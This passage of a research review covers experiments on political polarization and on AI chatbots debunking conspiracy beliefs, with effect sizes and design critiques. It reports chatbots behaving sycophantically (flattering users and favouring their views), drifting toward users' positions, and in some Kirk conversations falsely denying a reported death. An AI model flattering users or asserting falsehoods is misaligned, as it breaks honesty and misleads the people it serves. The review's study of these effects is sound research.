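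Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was tiny and not statistically significant. These averages could still hide a minority who moved against the evidence. If so, opinions should be more spread out among people who had received the evidence, but Guess and Coppock found little sign of this except in the minimum wage experiment. The spread was wider in some groups there, which could mean that a few people moved against the evidence or only that some moved much further than others.

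Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people on opposite sides of an issue generally respond to the same argument in the same direction and by similar, small amounts. The strong form of this hypothesis is that the effect is identical for everyone, and the weak form is that no group moves away from the position argued for. Coppock accepts that the strong form is sometimes false and defends the weak one.

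Evidence against backfire is not always evidence against polarization, as one of Coppock's own examples shows. He and two colleagues asked people to read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. Among 860 online workers, the article raised support by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and 0.54 points among Democrats. Coppock presents this as persuasion in parallel, since both parties moved in the same direction. But Republicans already liked the flat tax more, so the article widened the gap between the parties by 0.59 points, more than chance would usually produce. Among 518 policy professionals the gap grew by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance. An argument widens the gap when it persuades its own side more than the other side, and narrows it when it persuades the other side more.

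Coppock argues that people disagree so much, despite responding alike, because they hear different things. Republicans and Democrats read different arguments and receive different group cues, which are messages about who supports what. He treats these cues as an exception to parallel updating. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill tends to raise support for it among Republicans and lower it among Democrats.

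### When divergence is reasonable

Under Bayes' rule, the same rebuttal can push two reasonable people apart or bring them closer together. Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and Ben thinks it is 20% likely. If both think the rebuttal is half as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, Ann falls to 67% and Ben to 11%, as in the earlier example. The gap between them narrows from 60 percentage points to about 56.

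Now suppose Ann thinks the source is lying and that the rebuttal is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true. Her odds rise from 4:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. Ben still falls to 11%, so the gap grows from 60 points to 75 even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

A ratio of 1.5 does not require Ann to be certain that the source is dishonest. Here is one invented set of assumptions that produces it:

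| Chance of publishing the rebuttal | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Honest source | 30% | 60% |
| Source with something to hide | 90% | 40% |

If Ann gives the source a one-in-three chance of being honest, she expects the rebuttal with a probability of 70% if the claim is true (one third of 30% plus two thirds of 90%) and about 47% if it is false. The rebuttal is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises her belief. With these numbers, it would lower her belief only if she thought the source was more than 62.5% likely to be honest. Ben trusts the source, but he may be no more rational than Ann.

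Guess and Coppock accept that Bayesian reasoners can diverge in this way when they interpret evidence differently. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even the pattern Lord and his colleagues reported is consistent with unbiased evaluation of evidence. Polarization alone would not show that people are reasoning badly.

In experiments, though, distrust has usually weakened rebuttals without reversing their effect, as when Trump's campaign chairman disputed the FBI's crime figures. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) similarly found that portraying ChatGPT as politically biased made it less persuasive. In Bayesian terms, distrust seems to move the likelihood ratio closer to 1 more often than past it.

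### Arguing with a chatbot

If people's views diverge mainly because they hear different arguments, a chatbot could reduce the divergence by presenting arguments they never hear, or increase it by giving them more reasons for what they already think.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. GPT-4 was randomly assigned to weaken each person's view on an issue such as housing or immigration, to strengthen it, or to talk about something other than politics. The conversations made people less confident in their views, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that GPT-4 could make people more confident, even when instructed to. Sevi and Mekik, apparently describing the same experiment in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, put the average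 loss of confidence at about 4 percentage points and call the effects modest.

These results count against the fear that arguing with an AI hardens people's views. They are weaker evidence that it brings people together, because the researchers measured confidence, not position. Two people on opposite sides of the immigration debate can both become less sure while wanting the same policies as before. Views may also have failed to strengthen because people who are already very confident have little room to become more so.

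Other experiments suggest that agreement can strengthen attitudes. Smithsonian Magazine describes one in which American voters chatted for about six minutes with a bot that favoured either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Talking with a bot on their own side strengthened voters' original attitudes, which pushed the two camps apart. Rebuttal brought the camps closer, with Trump's supporters moving almost four points toward Harris after talking with her bot and Harris's supporters moving more than two points toward Trump after talking with his.

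In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tried to narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives on support for Ukraine. He recruited 811 Americans who wanted either more or less of it than the current level. Half talked with a version of GPT-4o that argued for keeping support as it was, and half with a bot designed to make them feel validated and more confident in their opinion. On a seven-point scale, the persuading bot reduced the gap from 1.86 to 1.58 points, or 15%, while the validating bot left it unchanged. People moved about 0.4 points closer to the middle with the persuading bot than with the validating one. Walter surveyed them again a month later, in what looked like an unrelated study, and still found an effect.

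Most people in both groups gave the same answer before and after. Some moved further from the centre, but this was not significantly more common with the bot that argued against them, so there was no sign of backfire. However, the result does not show how people respond when both sides see the same evidence. Walter's bot gave liberals reasons to want less support for Ukraine and conservatives reasons to want more, so any successful persuasion would bring them together. The same method could push people toward an extreme. The AI was not essential either, since Walter's second experiment, on immigration, found no significant difference between an AI, paid human persuaders and a plain list of the arguments.

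Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, studied which side people should take when arguing with an AI. Some of the 527 Americans in their experiment defended their own view against an opposing chatbot. Others played devil's advocate, arguing against their own view while the chatbot opposed them. Classroom experiments had suggested that playing devil's advocate reduces polarization, so Zhu and colleagues expected it to work better than defending one's own view.

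In the short term, people who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further toward the other side than people who played devil's advocate (d = 0.20). One likely reason is that the chatbot gave them the best case for the other side, while it gave devil's advocates the case they already believed. People who defended their own view against the chatbot also moved further than those who defended it in an essay with no chatbot (d = 0.43), though only 58 people wrote essays of any kind. The researchers found no significant difference between a debate and a friendlier discussion, although they had also predicted that a combative style would backfire on people defending their own view.

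A chatbot that starts out disagreeing with someone may move toward their position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either read an argument on a controversial topic or debated the topic with a chatbot. Their opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position drifted toward theirs, and it drifted further when the chatbot had personal information about the user. An argument like this could end in closer agreement with the person no better informed, which is a reason to check transcripts before concluding that people have resisted a rebuttal.

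### Did a chatbot with opposing values backfire?

The main claim of backfire in this research comes from Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked 336 people to rate their preferred level of US defence spending from 1 to 8, before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for a cut, argued for an increase, or was neutral. They report that a third of conservatives hardened their position in response to the bot that argued for a cut, and over half of liberals did so in response to the bot that argued for an increase. They suggest that backfire may be more common when a chatbot appeals to opposing values than when it corrects a fact.

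The neutral chatbot makes it possible to check this. Here are the changes in people's ratings:

| | Lowered | No change | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, bot arguing for a cut (35 people) | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| Conservatives, neutral bot (35) | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| Liberals, bot arguing for an increase (62) | 7 | 32 | 23 |
| Liberals, neutral bot (68) | 9 | 50 | 9 |

Among conservatives, 12 of 35 wanted more spending after a bot argued for less, but so did 9 of 35 after a neutral conversation. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to 30. Slightly more conservatives also lowered their ratings after talking with the bot that argued for less than after talking with the neutral bot. Wise and colleagues count no cases of backfire with the neutral bot, despite the 9 conservatives who wanted more spending after talking with it.

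The liberals were persuadable. After a bot argued for more spending, 37% raised their rating, compared with 13% after a neutral conversation, and a slightly smaller share lowered it than after the neutral conversation. The 32 liberals described as backfiring were the ones who did not change their ratings. Wise and colleagues classified them as backfiring based on what they said, because many argued fiercely or restated their opposition more emphatically.

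The ratings don't show backfire, but they don't rule it out. Many liberals started at or near the bottom of the scale and had little or no room to move lower, so any hardening would have been difficult to see. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out or failed to meet the study's requirements, and some may have left because the bot annoyed them. Asking all three groups how confident they were would have tested for backfire better than reading the conversations for signs of defiance.

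### Chatbots that agree too much

In everyday use, people are often more likely to use a chatbot that agrees with them than one that argues. Researchers use the term sycophancy for language models' tendency to flatter users and endorse their opinions. If people polarize because they hear only one side, a sycophantic chatbot should polarize them more than any rebuttal would.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, including how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their choice after talking with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

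The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. It still brought people's choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, though 82% of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result had expected it to push people further apart. The extra-sycophantic version also brought choices closer together, but by less, and the difference from choices made without a chatbot was not significant.

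This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions things the person had not considered. In the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate and more confident, whereas GPT-4 made people less confident when it argued about politics. People can therefore move closer together while becoming more confident, so researchers need to measure both agreement and confidence.

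Most of these decisions had little to do with political identity, and people may be more willing to seek out new considerations about an investment than about abortion. The evidence on politics is less reassuring. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues, covers four highly polarized political issues and finds that standard chatbots had no effect, while chatbots explicitly told to flatter or challenge people sometimes shifted their attitudes. The danger seems to lie in chatbots that are much more sycophantic than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models. They also found no clear trend toward more sycophancy in newer models, and people liked the extra-sycophantic version less.

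### Feelings toward the other side

Bringing opinions closer does not necessarily make people like their opponents more. Walter asked participants how much they liked or disliked someone with a very different opinion on Ukraine, and whether such people shared their moral values. The persuading bot did not significantly change either answer, though it did improve how well people said they could understand the other view. In the immigration experiment, he let people divide a dollar with someone who had initially held the opposite view, and none of the three kinds of persuasion made them significantly more generous.

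Zhu and colleagues found more encouraging results using a different measure, the gap between a person's opinion of people who agree with them and of people who disagree. After participants defended their own view against the chatbot, this gap narrowed by 0.34 standard deviations in debates and 0.27 in discussions. But these are before-and-after changes, and there was no untreated group to show how much the gap would have narrowed anyway. It narrowed more than it did among participants who wrote an essay, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay group.

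Anger at a chatbot is different from polarization. Wise and colleagues report that 8 of the 60 conservative men in their study became confrontational, and one swore at the bot repeatedly. The researchers did not ask whether these men came away thinking worse of liberals.

The best-known evidence that hearing from opponents can drive people apart comes from a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues. They paid Republicans and Democrats on Twitter to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the opposing side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats became slightly more liberal, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The study measured political views, not dislike of the other side.

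The bot result need not contradict Coppock. The bot's messages came from prominent partisans, so they carried group cues as well as any arguments they made. A month of them may have reminded Republicans more of who was making the case for a policy than of the case itself. Most of the AI experiments presented arguments without a party's name, so their results may not hold for a chatbot that users associate with the other side.

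## Debunking dialogues with a language model

Chatbots arguing about Ukraine or immigration mostly tried to change people's opinions. Conspiracy theories are factual claims, but many psychologists thought belief in them was even harder to change. These psychologists argued that people adopt a conspiracy theory because it meets a need, such as feeling in control or special, so counterevidence doesn't address why they believe it.

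Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs had little effect because of weaknesses in the rebuttals. They cite a meta-analysis of 273 results in which such attempts had an average standardised effect of only 0.16. A committed believer often knows more about the theory than the person arguing against it. Two people may also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard text may not address what convinced either of them. An LLM can respond to the evidence each person gives. The experiments in *Just the Facts* grew out of this study.

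### How the conversation worked

The first experiment, in January 2024, established the design used in *Just the Facts*. Participants described a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, then rated a one-sentence summary written by GPT-4 Turbo.

The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of participants to the debunking dialogue. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the person's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to persuade the person, in simple language, that the theory was unsupported. The person's written reasons served as the opening message, so the model could address them in its first reply. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, and it could not search the internet. The other 40% had a conversation in the same format about an unrelated topic, such as pets. All participants knew they were talking to an AI,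 and they rated the same sentence again at the end.

Before naming their theory, participants in the first experiment rated 15 popular ones, which might have influenced their choice. The second experiment dropped that list. It also blocked pasting, so participants could not easily have a chatbot write their answers. The two experiments together included 2,190 believers.

### How far belief fell

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the unrelated chat (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more (10.1 to 14.7). The often-quoted figure of 20% is the fall as a share of people's starting belief. By that measure, belief fell by 21% in the first experiment and 19% in the second, while belief in the comparison groups fell by 1% and 3%.

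In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who argued with the AI ended up rating their theory below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. Nearly three quarters of the AI group still rated their theory at 50 or above. Going by the published figures, that group's average rating fell from about 82 to about 65, which is between "uncertain" and "probably true".

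Costello and colleagues surveyed these participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from the ratings given right after the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Few corrections last this well. The release of Barack Obama's birth certificate, for example, reduced doubts that he was born in the US, but the effect was gone within about a year.

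The dialogue worked less well on people who cared most about their theory. Among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world, the dialogue lowered belief by 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Among the tenth of participants most inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general, it lowered belief by 9.1 points. Belief fell further among people who trusted AI more, though estimated belief fell even among those with minimal trust in it.

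Belief also fell in theories that the conversation had not covered. Ratings of the 15 popular theories dropped by an average of 3.1 points after the debunking dialogue and rose by 1.6 points after the unrelated chat. Two months later, the debunked group was still 2.5 points below its starting level. Many participants had never believed most of the 15, so their ratings had little room to fall. Ratings of the theories each person had believed at the start dropped by 9.4 points after the debunking dialogue, compared with 3.3 after the unrelated chat.

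In the second experiment, people who had argued with the AI also said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest supporting the theory, but few had been willing to begin with.

### Were the AI's claims true?

A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims GPT-4 Turbo made in a set of example conversations covering 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This is a small sample from more than a thousand debunking conversations, so the overall error rate could be around 2%.

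Some participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. In *Lessons learned*, a summary for health communicators, Kasra writes that the AI did not change beliefs about true conspiracies. The evidence for this is thin, because true conspiracies made up only 1.2% of cases, probably fewer than 30 people. These participants' belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the comparison group, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 to a rise of 52. A direct comparison did find that the AI affected belief in true and false theories differently, but that comparison cannot show how well a person with a true belief would resist an AI that was trying to argue them out of it.

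### Breaking news, old prejudices and a disputed election

Costello, Pennycook and Rand have since worked with colleagues to test the dialogue on conspiracy beliefs that might be harder to change. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covers two shootings about which little was known, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested it on centuries-old ideas closely linked to prejudice in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited Republicans who thought fraud had marred the 2020 presidential election.

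These studies also compared the debunking dialogue with simpler alternatives. After the shootings, some participants read a list of 15 checked facts instead of talking with the AI. In the antisemitism study, some read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. In the election study, some talked with an AI that called the fraud claim false but had instructions not to argue from evidence or reason. The table shows how many more scale points people's confidence in the theory, as they had stated it themselves, fell after the debunking dialogue than after each alternative.

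| Theories | Compared with an unrelated chat | Compared with a simpler message |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by participants (2024 study) | 16.8 and 12.3 | not tested |
| Antisemitic | 13.1 | 9.3 |
| Trump shooting | 6.95 | 5.6 |
| Kirk shooting | 7.48 | 6.5 |
| 2020 election fraud | 4.4 | 4.1 and 4.6 |

#### The two shootings

The shooting experiments used Google's Gemini models for the debunking and began within a week of each event. They included 472 believers after the attempt on Trump and 1,042 after the Kirk shooting. Investigators knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the model had few facts to use. It presented less evidence than in conversations about older theories. It argued more for withholding judgement, asked participants more questions and gave more advice about reliable sources. Belief still fell by about as much as in the Kirk experiment, when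 more was known.

People who doubted a plot did not always trust the authorities. The dialogue did not measurably raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because officials had not really given one. For Kirk's death, the dialogue raised trust in the official account by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated chat, but not clearly more than the list of facts did.

The follow-up surveys were about new events, so they cannot show whether belief in the original theories stayed lower. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to kill him. Among 270 believers who answered a survey about this second attempt, those who had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. In the preregistered Kirk follow-up, 872 believers answered questions about a mass shooting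 at a church in Michigan, and the earlier dialogue had made no detectable difference to their suspicions (0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −3.3 to 2.4).

People in the debunked group rated other popular conspiracy theories 3.3 points lower than other participants did, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who had returned. People whose belief about Kirk had fallen further also tended to be less suspicious of the church shooting. The researchers call this only suggestive because they did not randomly assign how far each person's belief fell.

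The method also has a weakness in that the AI can get recent events wrong. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, it wrongly insisted that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in their main analysis, and removing them barely changed the immediate effects. Outside an experiment, though, people could easily take an AI's denial of a widely reported death as evidence for another conspiracy theory.

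Dropouts weaken the comparison with the list of facts. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the debunking dialogue, 3 quit during the unrelated chat and nobody quit the list. The main analysis counts those who quit as not having changed their beliefs. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who left, the dialogue still lowered people's belief in their own theories more than the unrelated chat did, but its advantage over the list was no longer distinguishable from zero.

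#### Antisemitic theories

The 1,224 people in the antisemitism study gave very different reasons for their beliefs. Of the claims they offered in support of the "Great Replacement", a theory about a plot to replace white Christians, 60% came from one person each, so a standard leaflet could not have answered them all. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief in antisemitic theories by nearly as much as GPT-4 Turbo had lowered belief in other theories, but it had less effect on the quarter of participants who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly.

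A month later, people who had argued with Claude rated their theory at 70 on average, compared with 82 at the start and 67 straight after the conversation. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the effect remained. This is less than the 80% calculated from these averages alone, because belief in the comparison group had also drifted downward.

Attitudes were harder to change than beliefs. On average, participants felt no more favourable toward Jews after the dialogue. Among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more after the dialogue than after the unrelated chat. A month later, attitudes in this subgroup did not differ significantly between the randomly assigned groups.

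#### Election fraud

The effects were smallest among the 1,802 Republicans in the election study. On the broader question of how likely it was that fraud had changed the result, their ratings fell 3.6 points more after the dialogue than after an unrelated chat. The dialogue did not measurably change their trust that officials would count votes fairly in 2024, or their dislike of the other party.

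According to the abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy*, the strongest deniers changed their minds the most. The supplementary analyses give this little support. In most of them, the effect did not depend on how strongly people believed in fraud beforehand, and in one model the dialogue had less effect on stronger deniers.

It is unclear why these effects were so small. In the 2024 study, people who chose election fraud as their theory lowered their belief by 10.6 points relative to the comparison group. Hopkins and her colleagues recruited through the survey company Lucid, whose participants tend to be less attentive, but a supplementary experiment for the 2024 study also used Lucid and found an 11-point fall. The approaching 2024 election, in which Trump was again a candidate, may have made people less willing to change their minds.

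A much smaller University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found no effect. Of its 25 adult participants, 15 discussed election fraud and 10 discussed music. The paper concludes that short factual rebuttals rarely change beliefs rooted in distrust or partisan identity, but the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 16 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the 2024 study.

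### Climate and vaccines

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation about climate change, such as doubt that humans were causing it, feeling overwhelmed, or worry about the cost of climate policies. Talking with an LLM made people less sure of their reservation, but a statement about the scientific consensus did not. The effect of the conversation was smaller for Republicans than for other participants, and about 35% to 40% of it remained after a month.

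Matthew Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland found weaker effects when climate sceptics talked with ChatGPT. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes them as small, inconsistent and prone to fade, and *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* reports that they were gone after two weeks. Hornsey's comparison group read a press release about climate science, which is harder to beat than a chat about pets. *Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) then tested 2,405 opponents of wind farms. After talking with ChatGPT, people agreed less with misinformation and supported wind farms more, but some of these effects faded, and the conversation did not always work better than written information.

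People may also learn as much by looking things up for themselves. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* studied 1,201 people who already cared about the climate. An LLM that the researchers had supplied with climate data improved participants' rankings of climate actions, but not significantly more than a web search did. An ordinary LLM did no better than giving participants no help.

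The clearest warning comes from a vaccine trial reported in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child who was unvaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or whose vaccination status they didn't know. One group spent at least three minutes talking with GPT-4o, which had been given their main reason for not vaccinating. A second spent at least as long reading their government's leaflet, and a third was shown nothing.

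Compared with seeing nothing, the leaflet raised parents' intention to vaccinate the most (d = 0.53). The chatbot raised it almost as much when it wrote in its usual style (0.48), but less when the researchers limited it to three sentences at a time (0.33). After 45 days, only the leaflet still had an effect. Neither the leaflet nor the chatbots increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated. After starting the survey that contained the conversation or leaflet, 72 people in the two chatbot groups left before rating their intention, compared with 9 in the leaflet group, which was half their combined size.

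Unlike the conspiracy believers, these parents may have left a child unvaccinated because they had never thought much about HPV, and a good leaflet supplies the information they lack. A tailored rebuttal should matter more to someone with a detailed case against the official account. Still, the trial is a reason to distrust any claim that chatbots are effective if it is based only on a comparison with an unrelated conversation. After the two shootings, the AI did better than a list of facts, but bullet points are easier to beat than a well-written leaflet.

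### Reflection without rebuttal

The AI's arguments may deserve less of the credit if believers become less sure just by thinking about their beliefs. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, found something like this in a survey of 2,036 people. Their chatbot used street epistemology, a way of questioning people about how they arrived at a belief without arguing against it. It asked believers for their reasons and then for their doubts, and offered no facts of its own.

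Other believers never talked with a chatbot. Some listed their reservations about a conspiracy theory in a text box, and others listed their reasons for believing it. Belief fell in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. It also fell by a similar amount among people who listed their reservations about an ordinary claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. So reflection may weaken true beliefs as much as false ones.

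The experiment had no untreated group. The researchers had people rate several statements, then for each person chose one they had rated 6 or more out of 10. Some or all of the fall in belief may therefore be regression to the mean. Even listing reasons *in favour* of a theory lowered belief in it, which adds to that suspicion. Another explanation, from Meyer and his colleagues, is that people often think they understand something until they try to explain it.

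Their result does not undermine the 2024 study, in which both groups wrote down their theory and its supporting evidence before the first rating. That kind of reflection therefore can't explain why only one group then changed its mind. Dialogue might still work partly by prompting doubts that people could have reached on their own. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign believers to a rebuttal, reflection on their doubts, or neither.

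Evidence may matter most for the people who are hardest to persuade. Meyer and colleagues found no significant effect of any task on the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere. In the 2024 study, however, rebuttal lowered belief by 9 points in a similar group.

### Who took part

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who take online surveys for money. They agreed to take part and, in the 2024 study, had to pass a writing test and attention checks. Costello and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether the dialogue would work on people active in conspiracy groups, or whether models other than GPT-4 would be as accurate or persuasive. Gemini and Claude have since proved persuasive too, and *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) extends the finding to theories about health with a newer version of Claude.

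Who counts as a believer depends on the researchers' rules. In the 2024 experiments, 72% and 65% of people qualified, although earlier surveys had found that at most 50% of Americans believe a conspiracy theory. Someone who named a theory because the survey asked for one, and rated it at 55, counted as a believer. The shooting experiments had even looser rules and included people whose statements an LLM had classed as "maybe" conspiratorial. In the Trump experiment, this group's average rating for the claim of a cover-up was 48.5, slightly on the doubting side of the scale.

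### Are participants just being polite?

Participants who have a debunking dialogue may pick up on what the researchers hope to find, unlike those who chat about pets, so some of the difference between the groups may be politeness. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* raises it as a problem for experiments that measure belief just before and just after a dialogue.

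The best reply to the concern that participants just gave the answers researchers wanted comes from groups that could infer those answers but were given no evidence. In the antisemitism study, participants who read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory almost certainly knew what the researchers thought of it. Their belief fell by about 4 points more than after the unrelated chat, and the full dialogue lowered it by another 9. In the second election experiment, an AI that called the fraud claim false but was told to give no facts or reasons did not change people's confidence in their own claim.

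This reply is incomplete, because a polite, well-argued conversation may put more pressure on people to concede than a blunt statement does. The evidence on the broader election question is also less clear. The AI that gave no reasons produced a 2.3-point drop in the belief that fraud had changed the result. This drop was not significantly different from the effect of either the unrelated chat or the full dialogue.

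The two-month follow-up is a second reason to doubt that participants were just being polite, since it is hard to see why they would still be trying to please the researchers after so long. But the follow-up showed them the same statement again, which could have reminded them. Participants who guessed that the researchers disliked conspiracy theories could also have lowered their ratings of the other 15. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* cites earlier research which found that such demand effects are not a serious problem in anonymous online experiments. Together, this evidence makes it unlikely that politeness explains most of the effect, though it could explain a few points, which is all that the election study found.

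Records of what people do would be more convincing than ratings, because hardly anyone would have a child vaccinated to please a researcher. The HPV trial came closest to this and found no increase in vaccination. But it relied on parents' own reports and followed them for only 45 days, while the question about their intentions covered the next 12 months.

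## What makes an AI rebuttal work: facts, source or conversation

Unlike a leaflet, a debunking dialogue tailors its facts to one person's reasons, comes from a machine, and lets that person reply. Costello and colleagues designed the two experiments in *Just the Facts* to find out which of these features matter. They considered four explanations for the fall in belief, each with its own predictions.

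The content explanation is that people change their minds because the AI gives them good evidence against their own reasons. If so, the effect should mostly disappear when the AI offers no evidence, and a human with the same evidence should be about as persuasive.

The source explanation is that people defer to an AI because they think it is neutral or knowledgeable. If so, the effect should shrink when they learn that the AI is meant to persuade them, and people who distrust AI should hardly change their minds.

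The interaction explanation is that AI rebuttals work because the conversation is patient and private and gives the AI several chances to answer objections. If this is right, a debate or a single message should work much less well.

The measurement explanation is that beliefs changed less than the ratings suggest. The statement people rated often included evidence they had cited, such as "The moon landing was faked, because the flag moved in a vacuum". Someone who learned that the flag hung from a rod might lower their rating but still think the landing was faked. People also gave their first rating just after writing out their evidence, which might have affected that rating.

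### Taking the dialogue apart

The first experiment included 1,290 believers and used GPT-4. One group had the standard dialogue, and seven other groups each had a version with one change.

| Change to the standard version | People | Average fall in belief | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
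| AI told to be brief | 137 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| People told that the AI would try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Rated statement left out the person's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| First rating came before people listed their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| AI told to use no evidence or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

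Only barring the AI from using evidence clearly weakened the dialogue, removing about two thirds of its effect. The remaining 3.8 points may be partly drift, because this experiment had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic.

In the version without evidence, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the person to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

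The ban therefore removed facts, sources and logical argument all at once, and it added emotional appeals that may have put some people off. In one analysis, belief fell slightly less when the AI's first message relied more on empathy and talk of harm. So the experiment shows that evidence and reasoning together matter, but not which part matters most.

Each of the other comparisons could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, so any of these versions could have lost a third of its effect without the researchers noticing. However, they estimated a probability of at least 97% that each version kept more than half of the effect. A friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality might add a few points, but a rebuttal can work without either.

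Costello and colleagues also had an LLM rate the AI's opening messages for 16 persuasion strategies, which they combined into five groups. Each extra standard deviation of facts and evidence went with a 4.9-point larger drop in belief, and each extra standard deviation of sources and expert opinion with a 3.2-point larger drop. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy made no clear difference in this analysis. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between versions, because the researchers did not randomly assign how many facts the AI used against each theory. A theory with a lot of evidence against it gives the AI more to cite and may also be easier to give up.

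When explaining their ratings, participants whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Participants whose belief had not changed often complained that the evidence was thin, though some also called the AI biased.

Costello and colleagues cite similar evidence from elections. In experiments by Lin and others during the 2025 Canadian and Polish campaigns, AI canvassers became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

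People who said they had heard many arguments against their theory changed their views about as much as everyone else, so facts did not work mainly on people who had never heard the other side. Someone can know a debate well and still not have heard an answer to their own reasons. People who called the earlier arguments weak changed their views less, perhaps because they were more inclined to dismiss arguments in general.

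### One message or a conversation

In the second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, some people read one message from the AI instead of talking with it. The AI had seen each person's reasons before writing. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message, 14.6 points after the full dialogue and 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 17% ended below it after the message and 23% after the dialogue.

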